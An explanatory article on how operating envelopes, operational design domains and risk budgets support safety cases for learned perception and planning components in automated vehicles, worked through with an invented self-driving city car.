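# Operating envelopes in the safety case for learned components in driver assistance and automated driving

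## What operating envelopes are and what they are meant to prove

An operating envelope is a written description of the conditions (roads, speeds, weather and traffic) in which a maker claims that a vehicle is safe with its automation switched on. Carmakers and regulators rely on these descriptions because many vehicles now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Nobody can show that a learned component behaves well everywhere, but it is a smaller task, and perhaps a feasible one, to show that it behaves well enough in stated conditions and that the vehicle responds adequately when those conditions end.

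The running example from here on is a car that drives itself at up to 50 km/h on mapped city streets, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Nobody inside has to watch the road. The car finds pedestrians with a camera and a neural network that its maker trained on labelled images. All figures about the car are invented for illustration.

### Why a learned component resists the usual safety argument

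The usual safety argument for car software is top-down. Engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, refine the goals into software requirements, and check that each step satisfies the one before it. The final requirements must be written down in full, or engineers have nothing to check the code against.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what that requirement would be for recognising a pedestrian. Rules capture only part of the category, and both people and the network learn the rest from examples. The training set cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every input of some kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the images in it. Training sets also tend to include few dangerous situations, because these are rare. The streets may also change after the maker has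 collected the data, making it less representative.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard procedure this removes. They reviewed the software methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if engineers can read the implementation. If there is a specification but engineers can't read the network, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems. These scores count applicable methods but give little indication of how much each one improves safety, so they don't measure the level of risk.

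*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract but complete, and that engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. Traceability breaks at a lower level, where someone would have to specify what a pedestrian looks like. In an envelope argument, engineers accept that break. They state what the component must achieve and under which conditions, and then measure whether it does.

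Measuring a learned component's limits is difficult because its failures depend on the situation. A detector can work for weeks and then miss every pedestrian who stands against a low sun, and an average over all driving hides this. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a learned planner from NVIDIA that turns camera images into a path and a one-sentence reason for it. They ran 1,996 real driving clips through eight kinds of image degradation, including four strengths of noise, and called a noise level tolerable if the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. Across all clips, the planner tolerated noise up to 50 on their scale. At stop signals and intersections it tolerated 70, the strongest level they tried. It tolerated up to 50 in lane keeping and 30 when nudging around an obstacle, though the last figure comes from only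 seven clips.

Severe failures were more common at stop signals than in lane keeping, even though stop signals had the looser noise limit. Among the cases in which degraded images changed the planner's stated reason, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two worst bands of path deviation, compared with 2.9% of those in lane keeping.

The thresholds are uncertain. The confidence interval for the lane-keeping threshold runs from noise 10 to 70, and for the clips with a labelled manoeuvre, the pooled error at noise 70 exceeded the 15% budget by only five millimetres. There were also no collisions to score, so "worse" here means farther from the path that the planner chose on clean images. Still, the fourfold difference in severe failures is reason enough to distrust a single pass mark for a whole city.

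### Who must act when the system reaches its limits

Driver assistance and automated driving can look identical from the passenger seat. What separates them is who has to act when the system can no longer cope. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the reference that most of the industry uses, sorts driving features into six levels by the roles of the human and the system. ISO (2022), in its standard ISO 21448, sets the roles out like this:

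| Level | Steers, brakes, accelerates | Watches the road and responds | Acts at the system's limits | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
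| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2, and automated driving covers levels 3 to 5. The example car is at level 4. A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment. It can still contain a learned detector, and ISO 21448 applies to it.

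The roles describe what the designers expect people to do, which is not always what people do. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The maker of a level 2 system may count on the driver to catch what the system misses, but then the safety argument needs evidence that the driver will be paying attention. ISO treats a driver falling asleep behind a hands-free level 2 system as foreseeable misuse, which the maker has to analyse. At level 4 the maker has no driver to fall back on, so the car must bring itself to a safer state.

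### Three things called an envelope

The technical name for the conditions of use is the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system, or one of its features, was designed, including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO takes "designed" to mean "specified", and includes conditions of the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed. ASAM, an industry association that writes data formats for vehicle testing, warns against confusing the ODD, which describes the system, with a description of the world. When the real road no longer matches the ODD, the ODD stays the same and the car has left it.

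The operating envelope is the ODD, or the measurable part of it, in a form that someone can check. For the example car, it includes "at most 50 km/h" and "no snow".

A component envelope is the set of inputs and situations in which a single learned component has met its requirement in tests. For the example detector, this might be pedestrians within 40 metres, under street lighting, in light or moderate rain. Heavy rain at night is then inside the operating envelope but outside the component envelope, and the maker has to close the gap with another sensor, a lower speed or a smaller ODD. Gaps like this are normal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that limits set for the whole system do not always match the data boundaries that matter to a learned component. "Rain" is one entry in an ODD, but for a camera it means drops on the lens,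 glare off wet asphalt and faces hidden under umbrellas.

The safety envelope is a set of limits on the vehicle's own motion, such as a minimum following distance, that keep the car able to avoid a collision under stated assumptions. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, illustrates it with a simple rule taught to German learner drivers, that the following distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, so 25 metres at 50 km/h. The safe distance depends on how hard the car can brake, so when rain starts and the road becomes slippery, a gap that was safe a moment ago may be too short. Fraunhofer's researchers propose two thresholds for deciding whether the car then drives on or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. One threshold is for the remaining braking capacity, and the other is for the time the car needs to restore a safe gap.

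The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the noise limits and failure severities of their planner a "safety envelope", which is a component envelope, and propose writing it into the ODD. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* uses the same term for a set of known safe behaviours from which a learned component may choose, which is much closer to a limit on motion. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) reports that EASA, the European aviation regulator, defines an ODD for a single AI component. Anyone judging a safety argument therefore has to check what the evidence covers, because a test showing that a planner tolerates camera noise does not show that the car keeps a safe distance.

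### The argument and its premises

Stripped down, the argument from an operating envelope has three premises:

1. Inside the envelope, the vehicle is safe.
2. The vehicle stays inside the envelope or leaves it safely.
3. The envelope describes the real road well enough.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use a similar structure in their template for autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split it into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it, and they ask separately for evidence that the context is defined well enough. They leave others to define "sufficiently safe" and take that definition as an input. ISO offers a form for it, such as one accident per given number of kilometres,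 derived from traffic statistics, but someone still has to choose the number.

Showing that a car is safe inside its envelope requires a hazard analysis, tests of the detector in each relevant situation, tests of the whole car, and an argument connecting the detector's performance to the car's safety. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed that safety cases for automated driving set requirements for the whole system, while those proposed for learned perception covered only the component, and no argument connected the two. For example, knowing that a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians is not enough to determine how many people the car will injure.

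Evidence for safe exits has to come from tests at the boundary, which check whether the car notices that it is crossing and what it does next. An unnoticed exit may not cause any visible problem. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a system that has left its ODD and still drives normally, but could no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The paper classes this as a fail-unsafe state. It also points out that sharp limits can make a system leave and re-enter its ODD repeatedly, for example when the limit is a latency of 250 milliseconds and the connection hovers around that value. The same would happen to the example car as wet snow begins to fall.

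More testing inside the envelope cannot show whether the envelope fits the real road. That evidence has to come from outside the description, from recordings of the actual streets, weather records, incident reports and monitoring of cars in service. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes writing an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one under assumptions that are, one hopes, explicit. ASAM accepts that no list of road and weather attributes can ever be exhaustive, and asks only that an ODD classify every attribute on the chosen list as in or out, which makes it complete relative to that list. If nobody put flooded underpasses on the list, the ODD for the example car will still pass this check, and a test programme built from that ODD will leave them out too.

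### Safety cases and the four standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its writers break the top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or an analysis, and they often draw the result as a tree. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that international rules already require a safety argumentation before an automated vehicle gets type approval. In their experience, many in the car industry still write it last, after the other work is finished. They then risk fitting the argument to whatever evidence exists. For an envelope, this would mean drawing the boundary to fit the test data, regardless of conditions on the streets.

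Four standards shape what goes into the safety case of a road vehicle:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and leaves their nominal performance aside, a scope that ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft revision now out for ballot, keeps.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the specification or the technical capability of the system falls short.
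- ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both of these for AI elements, and leaves the hazard analysis of the vehicle to them.
- UL 4600, whose third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the building and judging of a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

A detector that overlooks a pedestrian in glare is usually working as trained rather than malfunctioning, so the miss falls under ISO 21448. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) judges ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083. UL 4600 is less useful to makers of driver assistance because it assumes that no human supervises the driving. ISO/PAS 8800 does apply to them, but ISO says in the document that applications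 vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to write its own argument.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. This gives four areas: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). The goal, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), is to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

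A scenario becomes hazardous when a triggering condition meets a weakness in the system. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. The weakness may be in the specification, for instance if it omits that people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians, or in performance, if the detector is supposed to detect them but cannot.

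*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate the search for area 3 scenarios. Software generates scene layouts, runs the navigation system through them in a simulator, and flags each layout that leads the system to violate a safety boundary. Engineers can then record the scenario as area 2, develop a mitigation, and move it to area 1 once they have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

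Suppose night tests of the example car show that the detector misses people under open umbrellas. The maker can retrain the detector, add a radar or slow the car down. It can also exclude rain at night from the envelope. But the car could still encounter rain at night, so the maker would then have to show that the car can detect when rain begins after dark and stop safely.

No one can list the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain in area 3. ISO 21448 instead calls for evidence that the residual risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises it. The standard also calls for monitoring to check that the risk still meets those criteria once the cars are on the road.

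## Writing down the operating envelope so that it can be checked

A limit such as "the car drives in light rain" is too vague to check, because two engineers in the same drizzle can disagree about whether the rain is light. The concept of an ODD has had the same problem. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain*, attributes numerous misunderstandings to ambiguous definitions and offers formal ones. A maker still has to do similar work on every entry in the ODD, which means choosing the attributes, giving each one a measurable range, stating how they depend on one another, and deciding how to ensure on the road that each limit holds.

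### Turning "light rain" into a limit

Published taxonomies already list the attributes, sorted into scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as weather) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic), as Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* explains. Deciding which ones matter for a particular car is harder, but the safety argument helps. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren (2026), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, use the ODD to secure the models and assumptions on which other steps of their argument rest. If the maker of the example car assumes that it can always brake at 4 m/s², the ODD has to limit how slippery the street may be.

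Heavy rain at night was inside the car's operating envelope but outside the component envelope of its pedestrian detector. Suppose the maker closes this gap by limiting the car's speed at night to 50 km/h in light rain and 30 km/h in anything heavier. The maker then has to define "light" with a number. The usual unit is millimetres per hour, which ASCS, a German association for vehicle simulation, also uses in its machine-readable vocabulary for ODDs. The maker sets the upper limit for light rain at 2.5 mm/h.

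That is still not checkable, because the car has no rain gauge. It has an optical sensor that detects drops on a small patch of windscreen, and the reading changes with the car's speed and with spray from lorries. So the maker calibrates the sensor against gauges on a test track and finds that it can read up to 30% too low. Rain of 2.5 mm/h may then show up as 1.75, and the software has to use the lower figure. The finished rule might look like this:

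> Between sunset and sunrise, the car may exceed 30 km/h only if every one-minute average of the rain reading in the last five minutes was at most 1.75 mm/h. A missing reading counts as heavy rain.

The five minutes keep the car from speeding up and slowing down with every gust. However, the averaging delays the car's response to rain. If a cloudburst of 30 mm/h begins on a dry evening, the average passes the limit within five seconds, even if the sensor reads 30% low. In rain of 3 mm/h, the average can take 50 seconds to pass the limit, and the car may be driving too fast for the conditions during that time. The maker has to show that this delay is acceptable or choose a stricter threshold.

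A tester can use a rain rig to check whether the car follows this rule. Only tests of the detector can show whether 2.5 mm/h is the right number, because rainfall is a human description of the conditions, not an input to the network.

The rule also ties rain, daylight and speed together. If the maker had listed them separately, the ODD would have either banned heavy rain altogether or allowed it at full speed at night. For "no snow", the example car needs one entry for falling snow and another for the road surface. The ASCS vocabulary records snow as visibility in kilometres, which is reasonable for a snowstorm but doesn't capture snow lying on the street under a clear sky.

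### Four ways to stay inside

A car can still drive past a limit that its maker has written down perfectly. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, set out four strategies for ensuring that a driving system does not leave its ODD. They developed these in a research project with Volvo Cars and other companies, whose final report is Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*. Some limits can go into the definition of the feature, such as a top speed of 60 km/h, and then the car has nothing to check while driving. The system can check others when it accepts a trip. Others again are static, so the maker can define them in advance, and the rest need sensors during the drive. Applied to the example car, the strategies might look like this:

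| Strategy | Limit | What ensures it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Feature definition | At most 50 km/h | The software cannot request a higher speed | Fault in the speed control |
| II. Check before the trip | No snow forecast on the route | The car refuses the trip | Wrong forecast, or a trip that takes too long |
| III. Static definition | Mapped city streets only | The route planner knows no other roads | Roadworks since the last map update |
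| IV. Measurement while driving | At night, above 30 km/h only in light rain | Rain sensor | Wrong or late reading |

It makes sense to move as many limits as possible towards the top of this table. Engineers can verify a speed cap with ordinary software methods, but a limit of the last kind is only as reliable as the sensor. The software that interprets the sensor's data may also be a learned component.

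Weather mostly ends up at the bottom. Gyllenhammar and colleagues want assurance that the system will not exit its ODD. Since snow can't be prevented, the car has to react early enough to be parked when it arrives, so the trigger has to lie well inside the limit. The maker might have the car end its trip whenever it is raining and the temperature drops below 3°C. The car would then also be unavailable on many cold, wet evenings when no snow falls.

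### Description formats

Several organisations have tried to standardise how makers write down an operating envelope. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD that uses it. Its scope excludes monitoring the ODD attributes and the basic procedures for testing them. A maker could therefore follow the standard and still specify a limit that nothing in the car can detect.

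PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, is now a companion to ISO 34503. BSI published it in 2020 as a taxonomy, which then informed the ISO standard. The new edition, *Operational design domain* (2025), removes the material that the ISO standard superseded and serves as a guide, with more examples and more detail on the grammar.

Version 1.0.0 of ASAM's OpenODD format, from April 2025, contains a data model and exchange formats so that a simulator and a test tool can read the same ODD. The format can also describe the current operational domain, meaning the conditions around the car at a given moment, so a program can compare those conditions with the ODD. A person can easily see that rainfall of 3.1 mm/h exceeds a limit of 2.5 mm/h, but can't check a hundred attributes every second. The comparison doesn't show whether 2.5 mm/h was a sensible limit.

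Under China's GB/T 45312-2025, makers describe more than they do under the others. The standard covers the "operational design condition" (ODC), which adds the state of the vehicle and the people in it to the ODD. According to OpenODC, an open-source project that has transcribed the standard, it has 144 elements in seven categories. Five categories make up the ODD (roads, infrastructure, surrounding objects, weather and digital information), one covers the driver and passengers, and one covers the vehicle.

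Mud on the camera or a worn tyre changes what the example car can safely do, even if the street stays the same. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* argues for the wider concept for this reason. Mut, Sauter and colleagues similarly object, in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, that the current ODD concept is static and does not deal with impaired functions. But the wider concept departs less from earlier practice than its new name suggests, because the framework in Warg's report already includes internal conditions, such as the time a user needs to take back control.

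The Chinese standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), requires the maker to mark each element as "allowed" or "not allowed". The system must recognise ice on the road, for example, whether or not it is allowed. If ice is allowed, the system must carry on driving. If not, it must refuse to switch on or, if it is already driving, respond with a reasonable control strategy. The maker can also state associations between elements, which could express a rule like the one about rain at night.

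The standard also requires that the system can continuously identify every element in the ODC. This partly solves the problem of unmeasurable limits. But the maker also selects which elements to include, so it can comply by leaving out whatever the car cannot recognise. An ODC that omits oil on the road, for example, looks cleaner, but the car can still encounter the oil.

OpenODC reports that the standard has no official machine-readable version and that each carmaker declares its conditions in its own format, so regulators and test laboratories cannot compare the declarations directly. This may soon matter more, because a draft traffic law would use these conditions to determine when the system may be switched on, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

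### NIST's operating envelope specification

These formats all start from the driving system and the conditions its maker has in mind, whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from the driving environment. *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021) introduced the operating envelope specification (OES), a structured description of that environment that supports what NIST calls "calculation-based reasoning" about how a vehicle performs there. Despite its name, the OES does not set limits for any particular car.

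*Representing Knowledge about Cyber-Physical Systems and IoT* (Griffor, 2021) divides the data into three layers. The reference layer lists what is worth recording, such as road geometry, markings and sight distances. The nominal layer holds the normal values for a particular road, and the actual layer holds real-time changes to those values and how long the changes are expected to last. Griffor labels the ODD "competitive" and the OES "non-competitive". Carmakers may compete over the conditions their cars can handle while all using the same measurements of a street.

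A worked example shows what the measurements are for. Suppose the example car's ODD allows wet streets and gradients of up to 5%. On one street, parked vans mean that the car can see a pedestrian only from 30 metres away. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / (2g(μ − s)),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, g the acceleration due to gravity, μ the friction between tyre and road, and s the downhill slope. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, the car needs 21 metres on a dry, level street with μ = 0.7. If the street is wet and μ falls to 0.4, it needs 32 metres, and if the wet street also slopes down by 5%, it needs 35. The ODD permits all three cases. Only the measured values show that in two of them the car has to slow down.

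In a talk reported in NIST's *Operating Envelope Specification for Assessing Automated Vehicle Performance* (2022), Griffor presented the OES as a basis for specifying behaviours such as lane changes and for setting acceptance criteria such as an acceptable distance from other vehicles. Griffor, Hajjaj and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Description for Assessing Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, developed this into a feature description, which combines the ODD, the level of automation and the vehicle's behaviour, along with a template for testing. NIST says the behaviour specifications are measurable. For the example car, "stops at least two metres before an occupied crossing" would be measurable, but "yields to pedestrians" would not.

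The main obstacle is the amount of data. Griffor calls the information in an OES "vast" and lists getting it to the vehicle as future work. NIST also funded a Virginia Tech project, VTTI's *Quantifying the Operating Conditions of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Vehicles*, and VTTI describes the result as an initial tool. Friction is especially hard to record because it can change within minutes and few streets have equipment to measure it.

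### Tracing the training data to the envelope

For a learned component, the written envelope can also show which data are missing. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's 2026 plan for a doctoral thesis, treats the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines models of how the vehicle and surrounding road users move with a description of the environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light. A "support function" assigns to each scenario the data points that show it.

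This lets us ask precise questions about a dataset. If supp(s) is the set of images that show scenario s, the dataset is complete when supp(s) is non-empty for every s. Support is sufficient when every supp(s) contains at least some minimum number of images. Rabe also wants to check the distribution, so that the dataset represents the ODD without bias.

The maker would first describe the ODD in ordinary language, split it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and write out the scenarios formally. The maker would then compare these with the existing dataset, collect images where there are too few, and remove those the ODD does not need. For the example car, the maker might find 40,000 images of snow, which the ODD excludes, and only eleven of people with umbrellas in rain at night.

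The second and third properties can conflict. If umbrellas in rain at night appear in 0.02% of the images a car records, a dataset with the same proportions as real driving needs 2.5 million images to include 500 that show them. Most makers would instead collect extra images of these umbrellas, and would then have to correct for the oversampling before estimating how often the detector fails on the road.

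If the recording car did not log the rainfall, the maker has to guess from the images which ones fall within a limit of 2.5 mm/h. To avoid such guesses, the maker has to decide which attributes to measure before collecting the data.

Rabe expects the method to shrink datasets substantially while preserving performance, but lists tests on three public driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) among the next steps. The method is a sensible way to find gaps, but the expected reduction in dataset size remains unconfirmed until those tests are done.

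### Missing attributes, unmeasurable limits and too many combinations

*Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (2024) regards an inadequate ODD as a major safety concern for the entire development because requirements, tests and the safety case all draw on the ODD. Comparing the three with each other will therefore not reveal an omission from the ODD, such as the flooded underpass. A long standard list of elements helps, and the Chinese standard lets makers add their own. Warg suggests basing the model of the use case on representative data and using this to argue that the model is adequately complete. This works for common conditions, but the data will probably not include an underpass flood that happens once in ten years.

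For the risk assessment, Warg also proposes an alternative to listing situations, which the report calls intractable. Engineers instead classify incidents, such as a collision with a pedestrian, so that every possible incident belongs to some class and the list of harms is complete by definition. This improves the risk assessment, but it doesn't help the car recognise an underpass that it should not enter.

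An envelope may also include limits that no sensor can measure, and friction is again the best example. A car's sensors provide little information about grip until the car brakes or steers hard. The maker can use a stand-in, such as treating every street as slippery when it is wet or the temperature is below 3°C, but this misses oil on a warm, dry afternoon. Alternatively, the maker can always assume the worst case. With μ = 0.2 on a level street and the same 30 metres of visibility, the example car could never drive faster than about 36 km/h. That is safe with respect to friction, but it always reduces the car's permitted speed by more than a quarter because of conditions that occur on only a few days.

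Combinations of attributes are the hardest part to check. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and testing each one once, at one test a minute, would take about two years. An eleventh attribute with four values would bring the total to over four million. Even with ten attributes, a dataset of a million images would average less than one image per combination, and in practice most of the images would fall into a few common combinations, such as dry streets by day.

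Rabe prunes combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a two-lane highway. This can remove many combinations, but it relies on a judgement about normal traffic, and cars do sometimes end up sideways on a highway. Makers who prune should record what they removed and why, because they create an unknown scenario when they wrongly remove a combination.

Griffor suggests grouping driving scenarios into equivalence classes, so that one test can stand for many similar situations. This is often easy to justify for a speed controller, but for a learned detector the maker needs evidence that the network behaves similarly across all the members of a class. Gathering that evidence requires some of the testing that the classes were meant to avoid.

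Another option is to test every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, or 720 in total. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all, far fewer than full combinations would need. These tests find any failure that one or two conditions are enough to cause. But the example car's detector misses pedestrians when rain, darkness and an open umbrella occur together. Three attributes have 64 combinations, and a suite of 30 tests can include at most 30 of them, so it may well leave that one out.

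## From a vehicle-level safety goal to a requirement on the learned component

A written envelope specifies where the example car may drive, but not how reliably its detector must find pedestrians there. The required reliability should follow from how much harm the maker is prepared to tolerate. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that the standards do not explain how to derive it for level 3 and above. In their reading, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk target down into component performance but is vague about how, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done.

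Werling and colleagues' own method comes from BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. BMW used the method to develop the system and get it approved, so the paper is a rare inside account of such an argument. Werling and colleagues warn that they sacrificed some realism in their examples for clarity, especially in the numbers, which therefore illustrate the method but are not evidence of how safe the car is.

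### The risk budget behind the Personal Pilot L3

The derivation starts with a product definition, which contains the ODD and a criterion for acceptable risk. Werling and colleagues use a "positive risk balance", which requires the system to cause fewer injuries per hour of driving than human drivers do, by a chosen safety factor, at each of three severity levels. Crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count. In their example, accident statistics show 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, which gives a combined ceiling of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before the safety factor. A manufacturer that removes difficult conditions from the ODD may face a stricter ceiling, because human drivers also crash less in the easier conditions that remain.

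Engineers next list the hazards, each of them a traffic scenario paired with a dangerous behaviour of the car, and give each hazard a share of the ceiling. For brief events, such as a vehicle cutting in, the expected injury rate is

λ = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where λₛ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_b the probability that the car then behaves dangerously, p_c the probability that a collision follows, and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone. Fleet data, simulations and accident statistics supply estimates of λₛ, p_c and p_i. Once the engineers have fixed a budget for λ, they can solve for p_b, the failure probability that the system may have. They leave rain out of this first calculation, because it makes a late reaction likelier but does not change what a late reaction leads to. It comes back when they measure the sensors.

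Some hazards are rare enough to accept even if the car never reacts to them. Suppose a tree falls onto a German motorway once in five years. It can hurt someone in the car only if it lands in the gap behind the vehicle in front, which would happen about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving. If one such crash in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injuries is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which Werling and colleagues accept without requiring the car to react. In a second example, automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so they advise leaving the feature out.

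A third hazard that needs a safety requirement arises when a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane and the vehicle in front swerves around it. This happens once in 50 hours. If the car carried on regardless, it would always crash, with a one in ten chance of a death, so there would be one death every 500 hours on average. To stay within a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters, or one in two million.

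Nobody can stage two million such encounters on a test track. The proposed solution is to give camera, radar and lidar a separate channel each, and to brake if any two of them call for it. Suppose the channels miss the obstacle zero, one and two times in 1,000 trials. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), so that a channel without a miss does not count as perfect. The estimates are then about one, two and three in a thousand. If the channels fail independently, at least two fail in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 trials to support that figure.

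That is a big improvement, but 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is still 22 times the allowed 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is easy to overlook because the paper prints the three channel estimates ten times too low in one place. The channels may also fail together, since radar and lidar both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. Shared failures are a problem for any argument that recombines claims about components.

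### When the first design misses the budget

Before simulating the whole encounter, engineers have to find out what affects each sensor. In an example, Werling and colleagues test four factors that might affect detection distance: the obstacle's offset, its orientation, the car's speed and rain. When they vary one factor at a time over 100 trials, they find that offset and speed matter. When they spread 96 trials over all 16 combinations of high and low values, they also find that orientation matters and that its effect depends on speed. They generated the data from a formula, so they know the second result is right. This is a good reason not to test a learned detector one condition at a time, since its weaknesses often lie in combinations of conditions.

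They then simulate 100,000 encounters with the partly blocked lane, drawing speeds, positions and sensor errors from fitted distributions. The estimated rate of severe injury is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all hazards combined. Speed contributes most, because the sensors report the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. A lower top speed would make the feature unavailable too often, and less filtering of the sensor readings would cause more false braking. But in the fleet data, the obstacle is usually there because the neighbouring lane is congested. So Werling and colleagues leave the sensors unchanged and limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic next to it, choosing the limit so that the risk fits the budget.

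The method has limits that better numbers would not remove. Werling and colleagues know of no way to show that a list of hazards is complete. Their risk estimates exclude software bugs because there is no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so they rely on the development process for those. BMW monitors the cars on the road, and the paper reports that all parameters are within expected norms, but it gives no figures.

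### A requirement for the example detector

The table below applies the same calculation to the example car, using invented figures. It traces one hazard, a failure to brake for a pedestrian on a wet night, from the injury budget down to the camera detector.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable serious injuries from this hazard | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Encounters on wet nights in which the car must brake for a pedestrian | 2 × 10⁻³ per hour (one in 500 hours) |
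| Probability of a collision if the car fails to brake in time | 0.5 |
| Probability of a serious injury in such a collision | 0.4 |
| Allowed failures of the whole car | 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter |
| Share of these failures reserved for perception | 3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter |
| Probability that the radar also misses a pedestrian whom the camera has missed | 0.01 |
| Allowed failures of the camera detector | 3 × 10⁻³ per encounter |

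Without the radar, the camera detector would have to be a hundred times as reliable. But the maker cannot take the radar's reliability figure from its average performance, because the figure has to hold for the pedestrians the camera misses, and they may be hard for the radar to detect too.

A limit of three failures in 1,000 encounters is still not a requirement, because it does not define a failure. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say that engineers have to define what must be perceived, including variations in clothing, lighting and occlusion, and then give a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. The definition needs care. Their example defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, which excludes a child on the kerb who is about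 to run across.

The detection range follows from the stopping distance, calculated as before but with assumed braking rates in place of friction and slope. At 50 km/h, with a half-second reaction time, the car needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry street, and about 31 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet one.

Now suppose that on wet nights the detector meets its requirement only up to 25 metres. At 50 km/h, the car would still be doing about 25 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. A faster reaction would hardly help, because braking alone takes 24 metres. To stop within 25 metres, the car's speed v in metres per second has to satisfy

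0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 25,

which gives at most 12.3 m/s, or about 44 km/h. The rain rule that allowed 50 km/h at night in light rain therefore has to change, unless the maker can extend the detector's range to 31 metres. The requirement might now read:

> On wet nights, at up to 44 km/h, the detector shall report every visible pedestrian in or about to enter the car's path while that pedestrian is still at least 25 metres away, and shall keep reporting them until the danger has passed. It may fail in at most 3 of 1,000 encounters.

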